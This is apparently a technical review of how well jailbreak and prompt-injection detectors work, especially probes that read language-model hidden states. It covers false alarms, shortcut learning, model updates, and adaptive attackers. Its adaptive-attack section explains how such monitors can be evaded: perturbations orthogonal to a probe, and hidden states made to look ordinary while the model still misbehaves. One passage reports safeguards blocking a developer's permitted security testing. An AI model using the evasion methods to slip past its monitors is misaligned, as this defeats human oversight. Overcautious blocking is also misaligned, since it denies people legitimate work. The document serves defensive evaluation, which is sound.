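Four defences flagged borderline prompts at least twice as often as ordinary ones, and SelfDefend flagged them more than ten times as often. HiddenDetect flagged both at nearly the same rate, and SmoothLLM and SaP flagged slightly fewer borderline prompts than ordinary ones, so the problem is less general than the paper suggests.

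The extra training data reduced false alarms on borderline prompts for all seven defences but lowered detection for six of them. SaP's detection rate fell by 32 percentage points, while its false alarm rate fell by only 2. SelfDefend halved its false alarms with no loss of detection.

The neighbour-rank result belongs in the "after" columns because a quarter of the detector's harmless reference prompts were already borderline. It is still the best combination in those columns, but the paper gives no result for this test without the borderline references, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the method. The small differences are also uncertain, because ten alarms on 500 prompts, a rate of 2%, are compatible with a true rate between 1% and nearly 4%.

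Training on harmless examples near the boundary can improve detection. Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic examples of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry. Under fixed limits on false positives, classifiers trained with these examples blocked over 40% more jailbreaks than classifiers trained without them. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions low scores can use a lower threshold, and so catch more attacks. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false alarms by finding the harmless topics that one version blocked too often and adding them to the next version's training data.

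### Weighing misses against false alarms

Instead of fixing a false-positive rate in advance, a builder can give each kind of error a weight and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

loss = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts at 50, the rate of missed attacks at 5, and the false-positive rate on borderline security prompts at 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that flagging an ordinary request is much worse than occasionally flagging a borderline one.

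Suppose a strict threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 20% of attacks, a middle one flags 1% and misses 8%, and a loose one flags 3% and misses 4%. If the loss is a weighted average of the two error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms and 5 on missed attacks, the losses are 2.0%, 1.6% and 3.1%, so the builder would choose the middle threshold.

The example leaves out borderline prompts because the data used to choose the Gemini thresholds contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the final comparison of probes but not the choice of thresholds.

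The weights of 50 and 5 look as if they put users' convenience far ahead of security. But they apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, one more missed attack adds as much to the loss as 1,000 more false alarms. In general, the number of false alarms that equals one miss is

(weight on misses / weight on false alarms) × (harmless prompts / attacks)

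Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1 for misses, under which one miss counts as much as 200 false alarms at the same attack rate. They changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The table compares the two weightings for the type of probe they selected. They also used the weighting to choose which of 100 trained copies to keep, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.

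| Prompts in the test | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Short borderline security prompts flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Borderline security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

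In a million short prompts containing 100 attacks, using the heavier weight on misses would catch about eight more attacks but cause about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. This is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than roughly 600 false alarms, which depends on what an attack could do and what happens to a flagged prompt. The test data don't measure either.

Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false-positive rate but found the results confusing, because a probe's score jumped whenever its false-positive rate crossed a limit. Weights are convenient for comparing many designs, but a limit like those of Sharma and colleagues is easier to defend for a running service, because the operator can see from it how often users will be wrongly refused.

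### Who is wrongly flagged

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If 1% of harmless prompts concern security, and a probe flags 6.7% of those and 0.7% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.76%. But a security specialist who sends 50 such prompts a day would be flagged more than three times a day, while someone who sends 50 ordinary prompts a day would be flagged about once every three days.

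The two rates in this example come from the Gemini probe. The rates for borderline prompts are imprecise because the samples are small. The reported percentages match ten alarms in 149 short prompts and seven in 61 conversations, and the true rate for conversations could be from about 5% to 22%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts as text, flagged 14% of the short ones and 20% of the conversations, so probes are not the only method that has difficulty with borderline prompts.

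A false alarm can block legitimate security work. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer ./techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security problems in their own product. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the developer would have had to wait several business days, send an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. They finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on one's own systems. This is a single case, and neither account identifies the Claude model involved.

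More evidence exists for chemistry and biology, but it comes from classifiers that read text and from whole systems. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% the model itself refused. This added 3.4% is about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26% of the harder ones in GPQA, which is written for specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

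Anthropic accepted an extreme version of this trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that many legitimate users would be sent to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August it cut the blocks by about 85% but kept restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

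High refusal rates don't guarantee that a system stops the right requests. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model set-ups on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a biological hazard. The set-ups refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* adds that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. For those systems, a stricter threshold on the same signal would mostly stop more legitimate research. The benchmark could not separate the effect of safety classifiers from that of other parts of each system.

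Language can have a similar effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a text classifier trained at first on data in which only the harmful half had been translated. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The remedy was to balance harmful and harmless examples within each language. A probe trained on similarly unbalanced data could learn the same shortcut.

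In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested how the language of a user's request affects 19 guards, most of them language models that judge an agent's next action from text. They translated only the request and left the action unchanged. The share of harmless actions that Nemotron 3.5 30B wrongly blocked rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 points in Amharic, but hardly at all in French. For the strongest general models, this share changed by about one point at most. ShieldAgent, a small guard built for agents, wrongly blocked fewer harmless actions after translation into each of the five languages.

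Averages over many requests can still hide severe failures. The average false-positive rate of one guard, TS-Guard, rose by only 2.8 points in Turkish, but for one Turkish instruction the share of the agent's steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%, which would have made the agent almost unusable for anyone with that request.

Automated moderation of hate speech can also fail the people it is meant to protect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a system that flagged 40% to 50% of harmless test cases in ten languages. It flagged about 65% of counter-speech, in which people answer or condemn hateful remarks, and 52% of slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. The test cases were deliberately written to resemble real hate speech, so these rates would be lower in ordinary conversation.

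An operator can look for such groups by calculating the false-positive rate separately for each language and field of work. Each group needs its own sample. To support a claim that the rate for Amharic is below 0.05%, the operator needs about 6,000 harmless Amharic prompts that trigger no alarm, however many English prompts it has already tested.

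## Testing on prompts unlike the training data

Developers usually test a detector by shuffling their labelled prompts, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so the detector can do well just by recognising the source. Suppose every harmless example is an office email that begins with "Subject:" and every attack is a role-play jailbreak. A detector that passes emails and flags everything else gets a perfect score. Once deployed, it would flag ordinary questions and pass any email containing an injected instruction.

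Public datasets make this shortcut easy to learn because many contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, and hidden states carry plenty of information about which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on hidden states from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B to identify a prompt's source among 18 datasets. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

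### Training on one harmful and one harmless dataset

*False Sense of Security*, published in September 2025, trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe's training data came from one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The paper used at most 500 prompts from each dataset. It tested the probes on further prompts from the same sources and on three unseen datasets: the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench, and the harmless Dolly. The table gives the results for three of the models.

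| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on the same sources | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 31% | 43% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100% | 17% | 22% | 21% |
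| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Across all seven models, the probes were more than 98% accurate on the training sources but caught only 0% to 43% of the unseen harmful prompts. Larger models did not help, and probes on Llama-3.1-70B caught fewer harmful prompts than those on the 8B version in every comparison. Reading the first or middle layer instead of the last made little difference.

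Flagging prompts at random would have caught half of them, so a result near zero suggests that the probe had learned a rule that gave the opposite of the right answer on the new data. The rule may have depended on sentence form. Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", and so does AdvBench. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do well on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca but miss nearly all of AdvBench. The researchers did not test this explanation. They also reported no AUROC for the unseen datasets, so some probes may have ranked the prompts better than these figures suggest and failed mainly because the threshold was wrong.

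To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. After GPT-4o changed the structure of the rewrites, the probes flagged at most 17%.

The researchers conclude that the probes relied heavily on how a request was phrased. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain because some of the rewrites may have been very odd. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rephrasing such sentences may have made them more natural as well as changing their structure.

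Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the borderline harmless prompts in a test set called XSTest. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the training sources, and usually above 95%. Word counts were therefore enough to pass the original test, but this doesn't show that the probes used the same words.

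A builder could fairly argue that nobody should deploy a probe trained on a few hundred harmful prompts from one dataset. When all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, any difference between the sources predicts the label.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin's February 2026 study largely answers this objection. Its benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secret passwords, and harmless text. For leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, trained a probe on all but one of the resulting 17, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each had been left out once.

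A logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Between the same two tests, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two small Qwen models.

Six of the datasets come with their own test prompts, so Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

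| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when the source was in training | Accuracy when it was held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and instruction hijacking, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |
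| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |

When Enron was held out of training, the false-positive rate on it rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The remaining email training data came mainly from two injection datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, and was mostly attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate email formatting itself with attacks.

Results also varied greatly between datasets of the same kind. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench, though both contain harmful requests. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. On BIPIA, accuracy was 63% at the last layer and 7% at layer 19. A good result on one model or layer therefore may not carry over to another.

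The overall AUROC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it may reflect differences between the probes' scales as well as how well each probe ranks prompts. Within single datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

### Shortcut features and attempts to remove them

To find the shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one prompt. A classifier gives each feature j a weight w(j). Fomin measured how much of the weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

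retention(j) = min over datasets i of [ w(j) without dataset i / w(j) with all datasets ]

If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03, which means the classifier relied on that feature almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is fairly arbitrary, and on Llama the count would be 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

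Comparing how often each shortcut is active on malicious and harmless prompts would miss some shortcuts. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they looked like useful signs of an attack until the builder removed the right dataset.

Deleting all 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information. These particular shortcuts therefore don't explain the gap between the two tests.

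Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the probe so that its internal features would not identify the dataset. None changed accuracy on held-out datasets by more than two percentage points. The largest gain, 0.7 points, came from deleting shortcut features on Gemma.

One attempted remedy removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset, but this lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also identify attacks, so removing it can make attacks harder to detect.

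### Comparison with detectors that read text

Fomin compared the probe with three text-based guards, adjusting its threshold each time to match the guard's false-positive rate. The guards were PromptGuard 2 (a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections), Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B instructed to act as a judge. The probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested. The table gives detection rates, with a dash where a guard could not process the format.

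| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents | Injections in tool outputs | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | – | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | – | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 86% | 60% | 7% | 22% | 32% |
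| Probe | 4.4% | 67% | 63% | 65% | 95% | 63% |

The probe did better than Llama Guard on everything except plain harmful requests. At equal false-positive rates, the figures show PromptGuard 2 ahead of the probe on injections in documents, although Fomin states that the probe leads on injections. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which is closer to what a busy service could tolerate, PromptGuard 2 caught nearly twice as many document injections as the probe and more than twice as many jailbreaks.

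The judge did poorly on injections partly because of its instructions. In a separate test, changing the instructions raised its detection rate from 11% to 93%, but at 93% it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. With three worked examples in its instructions, it caught 46% of injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68% at about the same false-positive rate.

### How much is signal and how much is shortcut

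Broader training data helps. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes in *False Sense of Security* caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the training set, while Fomin's caught 91% without being trained on AdvBench. Fomin's also raised fewer false alarms on Dolly, 0.4% compared with 6% or 14%. They caught more of HarmBench too, but still only 43%, compared with 8% or 29%. The two studies used different classifiers and token positions, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

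Much of the benefit came from having similar attacks in the training data. When Fomin held out both AdvBench and HarmBench, so that the probe had no dataset of plain harmful requests to learn from, the detection rate on them fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, holding out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point. Accuracy was already low with one dataset held out, at 71% for jailbreaks and 62% for prompt injections, which suggests that the datasets in each category had little in common that the probe could use.

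A probe can learn to detect more than alarming words if those words appear in both safe and unsafe training prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which contains such pairs. On prompt types absent from training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's borderline harmless prompts.

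Hidden states therefore carry a signal that survives a change of dataset, but probes trained in the usual way learn shortcuts along with it. The models themselves could often tell safe prompts from unsafe ones when asked, so the probes had failed to extract information that the models could use. In *False Sense of Security*, three of the models correctly classified 96% to 100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly when instructed to judge their safety.

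### Long prompts, conversations and rewritten attacks

Kramár and colleagues designed their January 2026 tests of Gemini probes to include changes that a real service would face. Their ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, and their ordinary prompts for choosing the threshold and testing came from another. They chose the threshold using only non-coding prompts and tested on only coding prompts, so that the threshold could not be fitted to the test data.

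The training data included just 41 multi-turn attacks. For the tests, Kramár and colleagues made very long prompts by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the final repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic.

Two further test sets contained reworded versions of short attacks. For one, the researchers applied a list of known jailbreak techniques. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and another model checked that the replies were still harmful.

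The table compares the errors of four probes with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts as text. The probes were all trained without very long prompts, except in the third column. The selected probe uses the highest average over ten-token windows.

| Error | Mean probe | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
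| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99% | 88% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63% | 36% | 29% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Recast attacks missed | 48% | 43% | 36% | 42% | 21% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

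Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses on very long attacks from 88% to 1%. It also raised the training cost 22-fold, partly because hidden states did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe did almost as well without long training data, missing seven of 231 attacks (3%). With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

Training on long examples helped much less with the other weaknesses. The attention probe trained this way still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of recast ones. Adding more multi-turn examples is the obvious next step for catching multi-turn attacks, but the study did not test how much this would help.

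The selected probe missed fewer jailbreaks than plain attacks, even though the researchers had made the jailbreaks by disguising the plain attacks. The disguise may have added text that made the probe more likely to flag them. Rewriting the same requests as stories made the probe miss more of them (42%). A test using only known jailbreak techniques would have made this probe look much safer than it was.

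Kramár and colleagues chose their probe after comparing designs on the test data, so its figures may be slightly inflated. It was also less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations and recast attacks, which suggests that the difficulty is partly due to the probe and not just the prompts.

### When the model changes

A detector can also receive unfamiliar hidden states when the prompts stay the same but the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information or requests a model should refuse, then applied them unchanged to updated versions.

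Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the probe's task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests to refuse. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still contained the information the probes needed, but in a different form.

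Other studies found much smaller changes in ranking. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to chat and reasoning models made from them. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models, in which the AUROC at the selected layers never changed by more than 0.006.

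Token position may explain part of the disagreement. Duan read only the last token of the prompt after the chat formatting, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and Shire and Kim averaged many more. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Its probes for recognising a text's author transferred well from base models to their trained successors when they read the text itself, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer. The studies also used different updates and layers, and no study has directly tested these causes separately.

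A threshold may stop working even when the detector still ranks prompts correctly. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the highest 1%. If an update then raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same, but the detector flags 9% of harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, but the rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. In another comparison, updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 reduced false positives by about 95% but cut the detection rate from 74% to 37%. An operator who watched only for complaints about false positives would probably have thought the detector had improved.

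Correcting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the prompts' scores to choose a new threshold. This brought the average false-positive rate to within 4% of its target in their first nine comparisons. However, the stored prompts must be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

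If the ranking has deteriorated, Duan repairs it by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a mapping from the new hidden states to the old ones. This met Duan's criteria for success in all 111 cases that needed repair. A new threshold is still needed. When Shire and Kim tried one version of the mapping, the false-positive rate at the old threshold differed from its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

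### A change of language

There is little direct evidence on how probes handle an unfamiliar language. In the closest test, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 56% of Fomin's multilingual jailbreaks when that dataset was held out of training. Language may not be why it missed the rest, because the attacks also came from a different source, and the probe caught only 43% of HarmBench in English. A cleaner test would compare results on the same harmful and harmless prompts before and after translation. *False Sense of Security* mainly used English data, so it doesn't settle the question either.

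### A test protocol

The following procedure uses public datasets and a sample of the service's own traffic. Logistic regression probes train in minutes once the builder has saved the hidden states, so most of the work is preparing the prompts.

1. Record the source, language, format and kind of attack for every prompt. Remove duplicates across datasets, because the same prompt could otherwise appear in both training and test data. About a tenth of Fomin's prompts were exact duplicates of prompts in other datasets, all of them harmless.
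2. Set aside a final test set from sources that nobody will use for training, choosing a layer or setting a threshold. Decide in advance what detection rate each kind of attack requires and how many false alarms are acceptable.
3. Train a classifier to predict each prompt's source from its hidden states. If it succeeds easily, add harmless prompts in the same formats as the attacks, such as ordinary emails alongside emails with injections.
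4. Hold out one dataset at a time, then one whole kind of attack at a time. In each round, choose the layer and threshold using only the remaining data. Report every dataset separately, including the worst.
5. Train a word-count classifier on the same data and run at least one text-based guard. Compare all the detectors at the false-positive rate the service can accept.
6. Test borderline harmless prompts, and harmless rewrites that keep the structure of real attacks. Have a person check that the rewrites make sense.
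7. Take one set of harmful requests and change one thing at a time: place them at different points in long documents, spread them over several turns, recast them as stories, and translate them. Make the same changes to harmless requests, so that the test also measures false alarms.
8. Run the chosen detector once on the final test set. Use at least 100 independent attacks of each important kind. Even if the detector catches all 100, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.
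9. Repeat the test on stored prompts after any change to the model, including quantisation, fine-tuning or a new system prompt. Reset the threshold with harmless prompts first, then measure detection with labelled attacks. Retrain the probe if detection has fallen below the limit from step 2.

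## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

In most tests so far, researchers prepared the attacks without regard to the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and can keep changing a prompt until it passes. Detectors that read hidden states have usually caught far fewer adaptive attacks than standard ones, and their results on standard attacks predict the size of the drop poorly.

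### What a test has to report

The result of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker knew, how hard they tried and what counted as success. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights and the detector. Other attackers know roughly how the detector works but can only submit prompts and see which ones it blocks. Effort can be measured in optimisation steps, queries or hours of work, and a detector that withstands 600 optimisation steps may not withstand 6,000.

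The attacker wants to make the model misbehave without being flagged. An attack fails if the prompt passes the detector because it no longer asks for anything harmful, or if the system blocks the harmful reply. The most useful figure is therefore the share of attempts that make the model misbehave and go unflagged.

Testers need to count this share directly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced the neighbour-rank detector, instead calculates it from two separate rates:

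estimated share = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

This is correct only if successful attacks are exactly as likely to be flagged as unsuccessful ones. With a success rate a and a miss rate m, the true share can be anywhere between these limits:

max(0, a + m − 1) ≤ share ≤ min(a, m)

In one of the paper's tests, 38% of attacks produced a harmful reply and the detector missed 48% of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 18% for attacks that did both, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 38%. The paper's figures therefore don't establish its conclusion that this share never exceeded 19% in any test of its detector.

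Success and detection can be strongly related in practice. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. In the first phase, the assistant did exactly what the attacker wanted in about 12% of flagged submissions but in under 2% of unflagged ones. Multiplying the overall rates of success and non-detection would suggest that 3.3% of submissions succeeded without being flagged, four times the true figure of 0.8%. Part of the gap probably comes from participants who submitted harmless text to see how the defences reacted.

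### Why detectors fail

A model can give the same reply from many different hidden states, and a detector measures only some features of those states. A linear probe, the simplest case, gives a hidden state h the score w · h + b. If an attack adds v to h, the score changes by w · v, which is zero when v is at a right angle to w. If h has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w. Changes along these directions leave the score the same, however large they are, and some of them may turn a refusal into an answer.

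An attacker can't set the hidden state directly and has to find a text that produces it. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens.

In December 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers with full access could make a model's hidden states look ordinary to several kinds of detector while the model still behaved harmfully.

A detector that reads more layers leaves the attacker less freedom, but taking many measurements doesn't make it secure. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that attackers have beaten Mahalanobis detectors that read thousands of dimensions. It matters more that the detector measures something the attack needs to work, because the attacker then has to give up some success to avoid detection.

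Some results show this trade-off. As attackers put more emphasis on evasion in one series of attacks on the neighbour-rank detector, detection fell from 80% to 29%, but the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply also fell, from 62% to 21%. The email contest also suggests it, since the submissions that controlled the assistant best were also the ones the defences flagged most.

Mitra (2026) argues in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that any defence that compares one layer's hidden state with a harmless reference region will let through an attack whose hidden state lies inside that region. This is true almost by definition, but only experiments can show how hard it is for an attack to reach the region and still produce the harmful behaviour.

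### A link between detection and classification

Research on images gives a reason to doubt very strong claims about detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that withstands changes to an image up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, although the classifier may be too slow to use in practice.

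Let d measure the distance between two inputs, and let f be a system that either labels an input or rejects it. For an input x with the correct label y, f is robust at distance ε if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or "reject" whenever d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The new classifier g has no reject option. Given an input x̂ that someone may have altered, it works as follows:

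1. If f gives x̂ a label, g returns that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, g searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, g guesses.

Suppose f is robust at distance ε for x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If f accepts x̂, its label must be y. If f rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

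d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within the distance at which f either answers y or rejects. Since f accepted x′, it answered y, and g is correct.

In a small example, inputs are points on a line, with an original harmless input at 0 and an original harmful one at 10. The detector labels everything up to 1 as harmless and everything from 9 up as harmful, and rejects the points between. It is robust at a distance of 6, because if either original is moved by up to 6, the detector either labels it correctly or rejects it. If an attacker moves the harmful input from 10 to 7, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 4 to 10, finds accepted points only between 9 and 10, and correctly answers "harmful".

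Similarly, if an error-correcting code's only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

The result also holds in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input if the classifier labels some point within ε/2 of it differently. If this detector accepts an altered input x̂ within ε of the original input x, the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of x̂ the same label. A point halfway between x̂ and x is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is correct, so the shared label must be right. The argument requires a halfway point, which always exists for ordinary distances between images.

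The search in step 2 would take far too long for real images, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier, but it can be used to check published claims. The new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A claim about a detector is therefore suspect if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built.

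Tramèr examined 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed accuracy implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. One detector's claimed accuracy was 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

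### Why the result applies only loosely to prompts

One can extend the argument to a chatbot by treating "answer" and "refuse" as the labels and a flag from the detector as a rejection. A detector that caught every harmful rewording up to some distance would then yield a system that decides correctly on rewordings up to half that distance. When the detector flagged a prompt, the system would search similar prompts for one that passes and copy the model's decision on it.

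The distance between prompts is hard to measure. Counting changed words satisfies the triangle inequality, but "How to make a bread" and "How to make a bomb" differ by one word and need opposite decisions, so no detector can be robust at that distance for both. A jailbreak can also change every word of a request and keep its purpose. A distance based on meaning would fit better, but nobody has one that reliably separates harmful from harmless requests. Tramèr notes a similar obstacle for images, where the usual distance measure for sticker-like patches does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

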